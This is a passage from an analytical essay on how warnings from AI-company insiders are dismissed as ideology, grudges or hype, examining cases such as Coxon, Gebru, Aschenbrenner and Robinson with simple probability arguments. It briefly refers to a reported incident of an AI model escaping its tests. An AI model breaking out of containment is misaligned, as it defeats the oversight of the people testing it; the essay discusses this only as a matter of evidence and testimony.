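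Most of this concerns who should control AI. A reader could agree with Sankar that a small and peculiar group should not run the future and still think the group is right about the danger. Bankman-Fried's crimes are a reason to check where a group's money came from, but they have little to do with whether AI systems escape their tests. The crimes may still sway readers, as unrelated misconduct did in Barnes's experiment on trust in scientists.

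President Trump posted about AI six times on the same day. RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026) reports that he called himself "the Hoax Buster" and said fears that AI would destroy the world were "even wilder" than the investigation into his links with Russia or the "Global Warming Scam". He also described a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres. Sankar and Trump were on the same side but made different accusations. The vanguard Sankar describes believes its own prophecy, whereas people who perpetrate a hoax know it is false. Trump also asked why AI companies would want rules that "will drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". He meant it as a taunt, but if he is right that the rules would ruin them, the companies are speaking against their own interest.

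The most detailed attempt to prove the charge is *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026), published in October in *The Stanford Review*, a conservative student paper. It examines the July letter in which AI employees asked for ways to pace development. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the letter. One of Guidelight's leaders, Page Hedley, has had an account on the EA Forum since 2015 and spoke at an EA conference in 2016. He was later a director at Longview Philanthropy, which had received $17.9 million from Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund.

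The case against Guidelight's other leader, the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler, is weaker. Wang notes that Adler worked at the Roots of Progress Institute, which promotes technological progress, and donated to a political committee whose funds come largely from Anthropic through another group. But Adler told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic "is the most likely company to get everyone killed". Donating to a committee that Anthropic also funds is poor evidence that he is helping the company.

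Wang shows that people with EA connections helped to organise the letter. He offers much less evidence that they changed what the 1,300 signers believed, or that the signers would otherwise have kept quiet. The letter came out a week after OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed the attack, which gave AI employees an obvious reason to sign.

### The backlash after Coxon's resignation

Tyler Johnston investigated the people making these accusations. He is an advocate in this dispute himself, as the founder of the Midas Project, a watchdog group that presses AI companies to keep their safety promises. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (2026), he describes using AI tools and keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 tweets and identify dozens of accounts that were attacking people who warn about AI. He sorted their posts into nine lines of attack, which included calling effective altruism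 a "doomer cult", tying AI safety to the "woke left", criticising METR (a nonprofit that tests AI models), and arguing that existing liability law makes new regulation unnecessary, which is a policy argument rather than a claim about motives.

All nine were circulating before September, and each spiked right after Coxon resigned. Johnston attributes much of the posting to an overlapping set of accounts with ties to the White House, the AI industry and its political operatives. He names Andreessen Horowitz, the *All-In* podcast and three advocacy groups that oppose AI regulation: Leading the Future, Innovation Council Action and Alliance for the Future. The White House reposted a Pentagon account's post saying America wants "Americanism, not effective altruism". But Johnston also found heavy posting by commentators with no known industry ties, and a few on the left who dismiss safety fears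 as industry hype.

Johnston picked the accounts because they were spreading this message, so his figures show which of them were loud, but not what share of all the criticism came from the industry. The spike is weak evidence of coordination, since a thread with some 170 million views would provoke a burst of replies anyway. He had better evidence in an earlier case. *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill* (Johnston, 2026) pointed to suspicious similarities between posts by more than a dozen conservative influencers who opposed a bill on chip exports to China. People who react separately to the same news will post at the same time, but seldom in the same words.

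Johnston and Wang both start from a burst of activity, trace the participants to common funders and infer a campaign. A reader who accepts this reasoning about the letter should also accept it about the backlash. Johnston partly agrees, since he says that the well-funded groups spreading the message about AI risk deserve scepticism too.

### Which came first, the belief or the movement

Even if most people who warn about AI belong to one movement, it may not be why they are worried. Some did get the belief from the movement. A student who joined EA to fight malaria, for example, might have changed plans after hearing from 80,000 Hours, the movement's careers organisation, that AI was the world's most pressing problem. Techdirt calls this shift from poverty to AI a bait-and-switch. Other people were worried first and went to LessWrong or EA because hardly anyone elsewhere would discuss their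 concerns, so their membership doesn't explain their belief.

Critics also often treat the movement's ideas as a package. Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* criticizes Émile Torres, who attacks EA from the left, for doing this. It notes that an effective altruist can accept the arguments about AI without accepting transhumanism, the project of using technology to surpass human limits. The same reply applies to Sankar's remarks about shrimp welfare, since an engineer who is wrong about shrimp can still be right about AI.

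People who were already worried when they joined still present a problem for anyone who wants to learn from insiders. They chose to work on AI safety because they were afraid, so a poll of a safety team will find a lot of fear. It is more useful to know how their beliefs changed once they were inside. Suppose a researcher put the chance of catastrophe at 10% before she joined a company and still puts it at 10% three years later. Her original argument may be excellent, but her years inside have given outsiders no reason to raise their own estimate. If she has gone from 10% to 30%, it makes sense to ask what changed her mind.

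Amodei's work on AI risk in 2016 helps defend him against the charge of hype but not against the charge of ideology, because a critic who thinks he adopted the ideology early would expect him to have done that work. The critic would still have to show that the ideology, rather than the evidence available in 2016, convinced him.

This charge is harder to apply to Coxon. He worked on pretraining, which Duncan (2026), in *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, calls "engine-room work". Duncan, a software engineer, uses Coxon's resignation to introduce a long history of the rationalist community that grew up around LessWrong, including abusive experiments and an interest in race science. He thinks this history matters because people from that community are now asking for the public's trust. It does matter if it shows how the community treats members who disagree. But to discount Coxon's thread because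 of this history, a critic would first have to show that Coxon got his beliefs from that community.

### Counting witnesses who think alike

Shared background has a real cost, and statisticians have a formula for it. Suppose that n insiders each estimate how dangerous AI is and that their estimates are equally error-prone. Let c be the correlation between any two people's errors, which is 0 if their mistakes are unrelated and 1 if they always make the same mistake. If one person's error has variance v, the error of the group's average has variance v(1 + (n − 1)c)/n. With independent witnesses it would be v divided by their number. The group is therefore worth this many independent witnesses:

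n / (1 + (n − 1)c)

Ten people with c at 0.5 count as 10/5.5, or about 1.8. The table gives the result for larger groups, up to the number who signed the July letter.

| Correlation of errors (c) | 10 people | 100 people | 1,300 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,300 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

If the correlation is c, a group of any size counts for at most 1/c independent witnesses. Even a mild correlation of 0.1 makes 1,300 people count for fewer than ten. This is the critics' strongest argument, and it should make anyone wary of adding up resignations or signatures. In the earlier example of a reported escape, ten independent employees with an r of only 0.2 raised a 10% belief to about 86%, while two would raise it to 20%.

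Even if insiders who share an ideology aren't independent witnesses, together they still count as at least one witness, who may be right. To dismiss their warnings entirely, a critic needs a separate argument that the shared view has no connection with the facts.

People can also agree without sharing an error. Two engineers who watched the same model break out of its test will give the same account because it happened. The formula covers only shared errors, such as trusting the same bad argument about how fast AI will improve. So c is probably lower for reports of events than for forecasts of extinction, though nobody appears to have measured it for either.

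A warning from someone with a different background adds much more evidence than another warning from the same group. If the correlation c between ten colleagues' errors is 0.5, ninety more colleagues like them add the equivalent of less than 0.2 independent witnesses, while one equally good judge whose errors are unrelated to theirs adds one. Geoffrey Hinton comes close to being such a judge. He spent decades building neural networks without any known tie to EA, and became alarmed only late in his career, when he saw what the newest language models could do. The machine learning researchers in the 2022 survey also add evidence because their backgrounds differ.

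### The accusers' interests and the opposite complaint

The accusers also resemble one another. Andreessen and Sacks are both venture capitalists, Sankar's company sells AI software, and Andreessen's firm funds some of the political groups that Johnston names. Disconnect points out that the same firm was one of the biggest promoters of cryptocurrency before it took up AI. Ten investors who say that the danger is imaginary may therefore also provide only about as much evidence as two independent witnesses. None of this makes the warnings true. As Adelstein told Roytburg, the fact that some wealthy people agree that a risk is serious "isn't an argument against it", and the same applies when wealthy people deny the risk.

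Other critics complain that EA is too close to the AI companies. *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026) says the movement has also grown too open to handing the future over to AI. *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (Torres, 2026) called Anthropic "basically an EA organization" and predicted that its IPO would bring the movement billions of dollars. *With Anthropic's IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad* (Shultz, 2026) reports that the IPO went ahead in November and made many employees with EA sympathies very rich. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth.

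These critics and Sankar describe the same network but expect it to behave differently. If EA money leads people to exaggerate the danger, listeners should discount effective altruists' warnings. But a movement whose future donations depend on Anthropic's share price also has a reason to go easy on the company, so its members may understate the danger. The disputes in November suggest that neither account fits everyone. Nolan reports that on the day the shares began trading, more than 100 protesters, including Coxon, gathered outside Anthropic's headquarters to demand a ban on using AI to build more powerful AI. Several prominent people in AI safety had already broken with the company, while others with similar backgrounds still worked there.

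## Dismissing fired and departing researchers as aggrieved

Researchers who have broken with an employer are also suspected of criticising it out of revenge. The suspicion usually rests on a dismissal, a poor performance review or an argument that the researcher lost. The reasoning is that such a person would attack the company whether or not its products were dangerous, so outsiders can learn nothing about the products from the attack. In Bovens and Hartmann's terms, a grudge raises *a*, the probability that an unreliable source would give the warning anyway.

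Employers seldom need to call a dismissed researcher aggrieved. Once a company announces that it fired someone for breaking its rules, the public can attribute whatever that person says next to resentment. In the dismissals described below, the companies' statements were about conduct and did not mention bitterness.

### Gebru and Mitchell at Google

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led a team at Google that studied the ethics of AI. In 2020 they worked with the linguist Emily Bender and others to write *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper about large language models, the kind of system that now runs chatbots. They warned that these models use a great deal of energy, absorb prejudice from more text than anyone can inspect, and write so fluently that readers assume the models understand what they write. That November, a Google vice president told Gebru to withdraw the paper or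 remove the Google employees' names from it.

Gebru replied that she would work out a date to leave unless Google told her who had reviewed the paper and what they had said. She also sent an angry email to an internal group for women and their allies, advising colleagues to stop putting effort into diversity programmes that changed nothing. On 2 December Google told her that it accepted her resignation with immediate effect, and that the email was not what it expected from a manager. Gebru said that she had not resigned and that Google had fired her.

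Jeff Dean, who then ran Google's AI research, told staff in a message that the team had submitted the paper for internal review a day before its deadline, though reviewers needed two weeks. He also said the paper ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. Some of his researchers found this hard to believe. One, Nicolas Le Roux, wrote that reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive material and never for how well they covered the literature.

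On both accounts, Gebru gave her warning before she left Google. She had also criticised AI systems before she worked there. In *Gender Shades* (2018), she and Joy Buolamwini showed that commercial face-analysis software got the sex of darker-skinned women wrong far more often than that of lighter-skinned men. Anger at losing her job can't have motivated either that paper or *Stochastic Parrots*. An older grievance is harder to rule out, since her email shows that she had been in conflict with Google over its treatment of women and minorities for some time. But *Stochastic Parrots* discusses published models and research, so readers can check its claims, and Dean's complaint about what it left out, without deciding how she felt about Google.

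Mitchell's case is more complicated, because Google dismissed her over things she did after Gebru left. In January 2021 the company locked her account after she reportedly used a program to search her messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. It fired her on 19 February, saying she had broken its code of conduct and security policies several times and had taken confidential documents and other employees' private data. Mitchell said she had been trying to raise concerns about race and gender inequity and about Gebru's firing.

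Both statements could be true, since an employee can break a rule about documents while gathering evidence of real mistreatment. Her dismissal might be a reason for caution about her later statements on working at Google, but it has little to do with the paper, which she had helped write months earlier. The paper came out with her name thinly disguised as "Shmargaret Shmitchell".

### Aschenbrenner's memo

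Leopold Aschenbrenner told Patel that in 2023 he warned in a memo that OpenAI's security was far too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its research secrets or its models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. He showed the memo to colleagues and a few of the company's leaders. After a serious security incident some weeks later, he sent it to members of the board. He said OpenAI's personnel department gave him a formal warning for doing so.

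OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner for leaking a document about how to prepare for advanced AI, which he had shared with three outside researchers. He said that he had first removed anything sensitive and that colleagues often asked for outside comments in this way. He also said the company told him it was dismissing him, rather than warning him again, because of a separate security memo.

OpenAI told The New York Times in July 2024 that the concerns Aschenbrenner raised had not led to his departure. It disputed his description of its security and said it had dealt with the incident and told the board about it before he joined. That contradicts his order of events, unless the two sides mean different incidents. A dated copy of the personnel warning would be better evidence than either side's recollection.

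He and OpenAI agree that he raised security concerns while he worked there, so his dismissal gives no reason to discount the memo. There is more reason to doubt his account of why OpenAI dismissed him, because he gave it afterwards, it makes him look good, and outsiders have mostly his word for it.

### Dismissals and a resignation at OpenAI in 2026

In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced an "adult mode" that would let ChatGPT produce sexual content. Ryan Beiermeister, the company's vice president of product policy, opposed it. TechSpot, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI dismissed her in January 2026 after a male colleague accused her of sex discrimination. Landymore adds in *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT's "Adult Mode"* that she had just been on a leave of absence. OpenAI says her dismissal was unrelated to any issue she had raised.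 Gizmodo's *OpenAI Safety VP Reportedly Fired for Sexual Discrimination Against Her Male Colleague* quotes her as calling the allegation "absolutely false".

The grievance charge only partly fits this case. The public learned of Beiermeister's objections from a newspaper's anonymous sources, not from a campaign she began after leaving, so there is little to read as revenge. The press accounts also don't include the most useful date, that of her colleague's complaint. If he complained before she opposed the adult mode, her opposition can't have prompted the complaint. A later complaint would look more suspicious, though a true complaint can also come at a convenient time for an employer. Her treatment of a colleague has no bearing on whether the adult mode was safe, but, as Barnes's experiment suggests, the allegation may still damage her credibility on that subject.

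On 1 October 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly giving confidential information to an outside AI safety organisation. They were later named as Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026), OpenAI said that they had broken "the trust essential to our work" but did not say what the information was. If any of them now criticises the company, its defenders can attribute the criticism to resentment at being fired.

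Two days later David Robinson published an essay in The Atlantic called *I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken*. He had been at OpenAI for three and a half years. He helped draft its preparedness framework, the policy for handling dangerous capabilities, and oversaw the safety reports for 12 model launches, according to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026). Robinson argued that OpenAI releases systems and then strengthens its safeguards when problems appear. He said this method "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures are getting bigger as the systems improve. He wanted precautions like those in nuclear power and aviation.

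Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) notes that TechCrunch reported no connection between Robinson's resignation and the three dismissals, though the timing could have been used to suggest a grievance. Robinson also took care to be fair to his former colleagues. He wrote that they "are smart, work hard, and try to make good choices", as quoted in Constantin's *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (2026).

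OpenAI's published reply did not question his motives. A spokesperson told Reuters that the company makes sure its models do not become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when necessary. This statement at least responds to what he said, and outsiders can compare it with what the company has done.

Members of the public suggested a financial motive instead. The Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, in *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), describes a commenter who wanted everyone who leaves an AI company for reasons of conscience to disclose how many shares they hold and how many they have sold. Another joked that such people have made enough from AI to say what they like about it. Disclosure seems a reasonable request, but wealth explains much better why someone can afford to speak than what he says. If Robinson no longer needs a job in the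 industry, he has less reason either to soften his criticism or to exaggerate it for the sake of a new career.

### A quarrel without an accusation

Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's work on alignment, left in May 2024 after an open dispute, but the company did not treat him as aggrieved. Goldman and Kahn (2024), in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*, reported his complaint that safety had been losing out for years. OpenAI had publicly promised a fifth of its computing power to his team, which was meant to find ways to control AI far more capable than people. Lawfare quotes him saying that in recent months the team had been "struggling for compute". Altman replied publicly that he was sad to see Leike go and agreed that the company had a lot more to do.

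Leike had competed with other teams for resources and lost, so critics could easily have dismissed his warning as resentment. But his grievance and his warning were almost the same. If OpenAI promised a safety team computing power and did not deliver it, that justified both his resentment and public concern. Safety researchers will often be in this position, because a company that neglects safety does so partly by overruling them.

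Altman's reply also let the argument stay on safety. It required an admission from OpenAI, which may be one reason companies seldom answer this way.

### Retaliation and the meaning of a grudge

A company can also create the grudge by punishing the person who complained. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004, after trying to screen out frivolous cases. Employees brought about 17% of the frauds to light, a larger share than either auditors or the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American markets regulator. In 82% of the cases with a named employee, that person alleged that the company had fired them, pressured them into quitting or significantly changed their duties because of what they had exposed. Many also said they had to move to another industry,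 and often to another town.

Ignoring accusers with a grudge would have meant ignoring most of these employees, who were exposing what seem to have been real frauds. But the retaliation was self-reported, by a few dozen employees at most, and it may be less common in less dramatic cases. In a 2010 survey of federal employees by the US Merit Systems Protection Board, about a third of those identified by others as the source of a report said they had suffered reprisals or been threatened with them.

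To judge how much a grudge should change his belief, a hearer also needs to know how often people who make false accusations fall out with their employers. Dyck and his colleagues could not measure this, because they started from frauds that had already come out. Suppose the figure is 95%, and the hearer thinks an accusation is 50% likely to be true before he learns that the accuser left on bad terms. If the figure for true accusations is 82%, his belief should drop only to 0.82/(0.82 + 0.95), or 46%. If instead 60% of false accusers fall out with their employers, perhaps because a company can more easily ignore a baseless charge, the same news should raise his belief to 58%.

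Both percentages for false accusers are guesses. The calculation shows that a bitter departure is such weak evidence because it is likely whether the accusation is true or false. This applies only when the falling-out came after the accusation. An employee who already hated the company might have accused it out of hatred, so a hearer would have good reason to set *a* higher.

### Statements made before the dispute

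The best way to separate a researcher's warning from a grievance is to find out what the researcher said before falling out with the employer. What Aschenbrenner wrote in 2023 needs no discount for his dismissal in 2024. If a researcher repeats an earlier warning after leaving, the departure did not cause it. If the researcher is suddenly much more alarmed, or adds accusations never made while employed, a grudge could explain the difference, and that part deserves the discount.

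Checking whether a researcher's warning came before her dispute with her employer can mislead. Some disputes, such as Gebru's long conflict with Google, have no clear beginning. An employee who expects to be dismissed may also file a complaint to make the dismissal look like retaliation, particularly if the law protects people who complain. Performance reviews can help in these cases. A claim of retaliation is more credible if the researcher had good reviews for years and got her first bad one a month after her memo than if the bad reviews came first.

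Robinson's earlier public record is hard to use against him because he was writing on OpenAI's behalf. *OpenAI安全团队持续地震！负责人离职，三名员工因泄密被开* (程, 2026) reports that his team produced a safety report for almost every important model, and that the one for GPT-6 Astra presented it as the safest so far. Its much calmer tone need not contradict his later warnings, because a company's safest model can still be less safe than it should be, and an official report is a poor guide to its writer's private doubts.

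Robinson's change of mind is more informative. Josh Marshall, a journalist sceptical of claims about AI doom, writes in Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff* that Robinson joined OpenAI in 2023 equally wary of the industry's enthusiasts and its doomers. After three years there, Robinson felt unable to rule out catastrophe. Marshall had been looking for someone from outside the usual Silicon Valley circles who had seen the work up close. He did wonder whether Robinson had absorbed some of the company's assumptions, but that is a worry about loyalty more than revenge.

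Someone who complains inside the company first is also less likely to be out for revenge, since a private memo embarrasses nobody in public. Aschenbrenner says he did this, and anonymous sources say Beiermeister did. But a researcher who went straight to a newspaper isn't necessarily vengeful and may have been afraid to complain internally, since managers would then know whom to watch. The former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research on the risks of advanced AI.

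Colleagues who agree with a departed researcher but keep their own jobs are useful witnesses because they have no firing to resent. About 2,700 Google employees risked annoying their employer by signing a letter supporting Gebru. But the letter was about her treatment and the freedom of Google's researchers, so it is better evidence about how Google behaved than about the dangers of language models. Hubinger's public agreement with Coxon supports a warning more strongly because it addressed the danger itself.

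Praise from friends is weaker evidence for a warning. J. Nathan Matias, a researcher who knows Robinson, called him one of the wisest and most principled people he knows. Matias (2026) wrote that the day Robinson decides a problem is too deep to solve from inside "is a day we need to notice". This should increase a reader's trust in Robinson's sincerity, and perhaps his judgement, but Matias was not reporting anything he had seen at OpenAI himself.

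### What resentment can distort

A resentful witness can mislead readers without saying anything false. If managers overruled a safety team three times and gave way to it ten times, for example, a former member might describe only the three defeats. Resentment can also change how he interprets what he remembers, so a slow reply that he once put down to a busy manager may now look like obstruction.

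Old emails and dated notes guard against faulty memory, but a former employee can still choose which events to report. Judgements about a company's culture are the most vulnerable to this selection because they sum up hundreds of small events that outsiders never saw. Leike's remark about "shiny products" and Robinson's about a broken culture are both such judgements. Whether Leike's team received a fifth of OpenAI's computing power, however, can be checked against the company's records, regardless of how he felt.

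The employer may also have a good answer that it cannot publish. Privacy law may prevent it from releasing a personnel file, its lawyers may forbid comment while a lawsuit is pending, and it risks a defamation claim if it accuses a former employee in public. OpenAI could hardly set out its full case against Beiermeister without exposing the man who complained about her. So a company that had good grounds for a dismissal may issue much the same short statement as one that was getting rid of a nuisance. The researcher may not be able to speak freely either if she has signed a non-disparagement agreement.

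Joshua Achiam, who left his post as OpenAI's chief futurist in July 2026, thought the company could have said more about the three researchers it dismissed. According to 爱范儿, he argued that the type of information they had mishandled mattered a great deal, though he did not believe safety researchers should have unlimited freedom to reveal technical secrets. OpenAI could presumably describe the type without revealing the secret, and outsiders would then know whether the three had endangered the company's security or merely embarrassed it.

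Employers' accounts of a departure need checking even when nobody has complained. Tech Brew (2026) reports that Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba posted friendly farewells to Elon Musk's xAI in February 2026, but Musk made it sound as though he had pushed them out.

An outside investigator could sometimes settle these disputes by reading the personnel file and the researcher's memos without publishing either. Google investigated Gebru's departure itself. In February 2021, on the day it fired Mitchell, it announced changes to how it handles such departures but did not release the investigation's findings.

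## Dismissing warnings as hype or competitive positioning

Critics who dismiss a warning as hype or competitive positioning assume that it helps the insider's company or one of its rivals. Critics who call a departed researcher aggrieved assume nearly the reverse, that the researcher wants to hurt the company. The charge of hype or positioning has four main versions, which differ over who gains and how.

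### Danger as advertising

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) summarises, then attacks, the simplest argument that warnings are hype, which is that an AI smart enough to kill everyone must be smart enough to do a business's routine work. Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society, coined the word "criti-hype" in 2021 for criticism that accepts a seller's boasts and turns them into fears. He was thinking largely of academics and journalists, who can promote a product this way without meaning to or being paid for it.

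Shareholders, including employees with shares, would gain from hype, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when Coxon resigned. But some warnings make much better advertisements than others. A claim that a model can hack anything might impress a security firm. Hubinger's statement that Anthropic has no plan for aligning a superintelligence gives customers reason to doubt that the company will be able to control what it sells later.

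The warnings of September 2026 don't seem to have been good for business. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, acknowledges that AI shares fell in the days after them. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes the AI companies as "in full panic" about public dislike of AI, which had begun before Coxon's thread. Both facts make it harder to believe that frightening the public is a dependable way to sell AI. They don't show what anyone intended, though, and Anthropic still sold its shares in November.

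### Rules that shut out rivals

Regulatory capture happens when companies shape the rules that govern them for their own benefit. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because it keeps out newcomers. If a law required a safety audit that cost $5 million a year, the audit would take half the revenue of a startup that earns $10 million, but only 0.1% of the revenue of a company that earns $5 billion. The large company might gladly pay for the audit if the requirement drove the startup out of business.

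*Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) quotes David Sacks's response to an October 2025 post by Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, in which Sacks accused the company of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy" and blamed it for state laws that hurt startups. In August 2026 he objected to a plan, backed by Amodei and Sam Altman, for an AI regulator modelled on FINRA, the body through which American brokerage firms police themselves. According to Shortform's *Dario Defends Himself, Datacenter Panic, AI Doomer Trap, Senate Toss-Up* (2026), Sacks argued that companies would in effect need government approval before releasing a model, which would protect established firms from competition.

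Anthropic's lobbying for AI rules does not show that its warnings are insincere, because a company that believed in the danger would lobby for rules too. Nolan (2025), in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*, reports that Anthropic was the only major AI company to support SB 53, a California law that requires more openness from leading developers. Anthropic also opposed a federal bill to block state AI laws for ten years. Gizmodo reports that it spent $910,000 on lobbying in the second quarter of 2025, nearly three times as much as in the previous quarter.

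The content of the rules is better evidence. SB 53 targets leading developers, so it burdens Anthropic and its biggest competitors more than it burdens startups. A requirement for approval before every release would fit Sacks's charge much better, especially if it blocked the publication of open models, which anyone can download and alter.

If regulation protected all the leading AI companies, their executives should want it. But Obsolete, a newsletter by the journalist Garrison Lovely, reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave $25 million to Leading the Future, which campaigns against politicians who try to regulate AI. OpenAI says he gave the money in a personal capacity, but the donation would still be odd if he expected regulation to eliminate OpenAI's competitors. Anthropic might expect to benefit from rules that would hurt OpenAI, but a critic who argues this has to explain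 why the rules would affect the two companies differently.

Critics also disagree about whether this motive comes from leading the race or trailing in it. Karpf distrusts Amodei's proposals partly because Anthropic is winning. An opinion piece in The Daily Wire, a conservative outlet, suspects Anthropic because it had just fallen behind OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra. If a company has the motive whether it is ahead or behind, the motive can't explain why it spoke up when it did.

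Michigan Public (2025) describes a New York Times investigation into Sacks's roles as a government adviser and a major investor. Sacks replied that he had given up technology holdings worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Reid Hoffman, who defended Anthropic against Sacks, is a partner at a firm that has invested in the company. Allowing for both men's interests does not settle whether a particular law would harm startups.

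### Extinction as a distraction

Lennard, writing in The Intercept, declines to guess what AI executives believe but argues that talk of extinction is "a highly convenient way to not address the already known harms". In her view, the companies gain because the public and legislators spend less time on data centres, military uses of AI and other issues they could act on now. She finds the timing suspicious because opposition to data centres was growing and some schools were banning AI from classrooms.

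Her charge is mostly about how extinction talk affects people's attention, so it could be true even if no one is lying. In a 2025 paper, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this effect in experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Headlines about AI catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, which still concerned them more. Legislators may behave differently, because they have time to pass only a few laws.

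After Coxon's resignation, anger about present harms seems to have helped the extinction warning spread. Fortune (2026) reports that three polling and research organisations found opinion turning against data centres in February and March, about six months before his thread. People who were already angry with the industry had a reason to share the thread. Coxon was soon due to appear at an event calling for tighter controls on AI with Senator Bernie Sanders and the right-wing strategist Steve Bannon, who both oppose data centres.

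In the Prospect article *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball argues that Silicon Valley has cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose inventions ordinary people can't understand, and that the danger of AI now serves as proof of their genius. He thinks they have come to believe the myth. He also criticises journalists for assuming that the people who make the technology must know best about its dangers. It is fair to ask whether these people are competent to judge the dangers, but the same question applies to an engineer who says that AI is safe.

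### Working for a competitor

Another way to dismiss a warning is to suggest that it serves a rival of the company it criticises. OpenAI pursued this suspicion in 2025 while defending itself against a lawsuit by Elon Musk. Musk had co-founded OpenAI, ran its competitor xAI, and objected to OpenAI's plan to change its nonprofit structure. OpenAI's lawyers subpoenaed several nonprofits that had criticised the plan, including Encode and Tyler Johnston's Midas Project.

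Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said that Encode had filed a brief on Musk's side and that OpenAI wanted to know who was behind its critics. Funding from Musk would have been relevant. Both groups denied having any, and financial records could have shown whether they did. By the groups' accounts, OpenAI asked for more than it needed to check this. Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, said that the subpoena also demanded his private messages about SB 53. Johnston said OpenAI asked for his group's contacts with journalists, congressional offices and former employees about the restructuring.

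The Midas Project was also an unlikely agent for Musk. It had taken no part in his lawsuit and had publicly criticised xAI for missing a deadline for its own safety policy. Joshua Achiam, who was still at OpenAI, wrote of the subpoenas that "this doesn't seem great".

Some AI critics may still be fake. Obsolete describes an investigation by Johnston and the journalist Taylor Lorenz into Build American AI, a sister organisation of Leading the Future. They linked it to two apparently opposed accounts on X, "Doomers are dumb" and "John Doomer". The second posted violent messages that would make people who worry about AI look dangerous. Anyone can open an anonymous account like that, but outsiders can check a named researcher's employment history.

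### The “orchestrated” resignation

Sacks combined several of these charges after Coxon resigned. Talking Points Memo's *Trump and His Advisor Describe Criticism of AI as a Shadowy Plot* quotes him telling Fox News that the warnings were "a well-orchestrated media op", meant to scare the public into accepting "a government takeover". Hallas (2026), in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*, reports that Sacks suggested the resignation was "orchestrated".

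The Daily Wire made the most detailed case, suggesting that Anthropic may have "deployed" Coxon to bring about regulation. It cited an exclusive story about him that The Wall Street Journal published shortly before he posted. It also cited researcher Parker Thayer, who found that officers of three groups that want to restrict AI shared the thread within 15 minutes. All three groups, or their affiliates, had received grants from Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, and Thayer asked what the odds of that were.

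How surprising the overlap is depends on what share of such groups Tallinn funds. If he funds 30% of them, the chance that three picked at random all have his money is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or about 3%. If he funds 70%, it is 34%. He is one of the field's main donors, so the overlap is less surprising than it sounds. The speed isn't very surprising either, since people who campaign on AI for a living could have seen the newspaper's story before Coxon posted. It is unclear why Tallinn's stake in Anthropic would lead him to pay people to restrict its business.

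Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes Interconnects, says that Coxon arranged the Journal exclusive before posting, and he suspects that Coxon also told AI safety groups in advance and asked them to spread the word. Lambert calls this "opportunistic media coordination", says it is normal practice, and rejects the idea of a conspiracy or an attempt at regulatory capture. His main reason is that nobody involved, including Coxon, knew the thread would spread so widely. Daniel Kokotajlo's appearance on Joe Rogan's podcast came out the same day, which made the events look more coordinated.

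Lambert's opinion of Coxon's motives is useful evidence because he has no sympathy for the forecast. He considers complete extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing, and fears that the panic will lead to restrictions on the open models he supports. Even so, he wrote that Coxon was acting genuinely and with good intentions.

Planned publicity is poor evidence that a warning is false, because honest and dishonest people both plan it. Someone who believed that his employer was endangering everyone would want as many people as possible to hear about it, and calling a newspaper first is an obvious way to reach them. The Daily Wire itself says that people should take the concerns seriously even if those who raised them had bad motives.

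Secret planning could still damage Coxon's credibility. The Daily Wire reports that Fox's Bret Baier asked him whether he had coordinated his resignation with any third party, and he said no. If messages showed that advocacy groups had helped plan it, his denial would be false, and readers would have reason to doubt his other statements about himself. Lambert only suspects that such messages exist. An arrangement with a newspaper contradicts the denial less clearly, because Coxon may not have thought Baier meant reporters.

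Lovely argues that no fake grassroots campaign could get more than 100 million views in a day, because otherwise the AI industry would have a much better image. This is a good reason to doubt that organisers produced the whole response, but they could still have helped to start it.

### Alexander's reply

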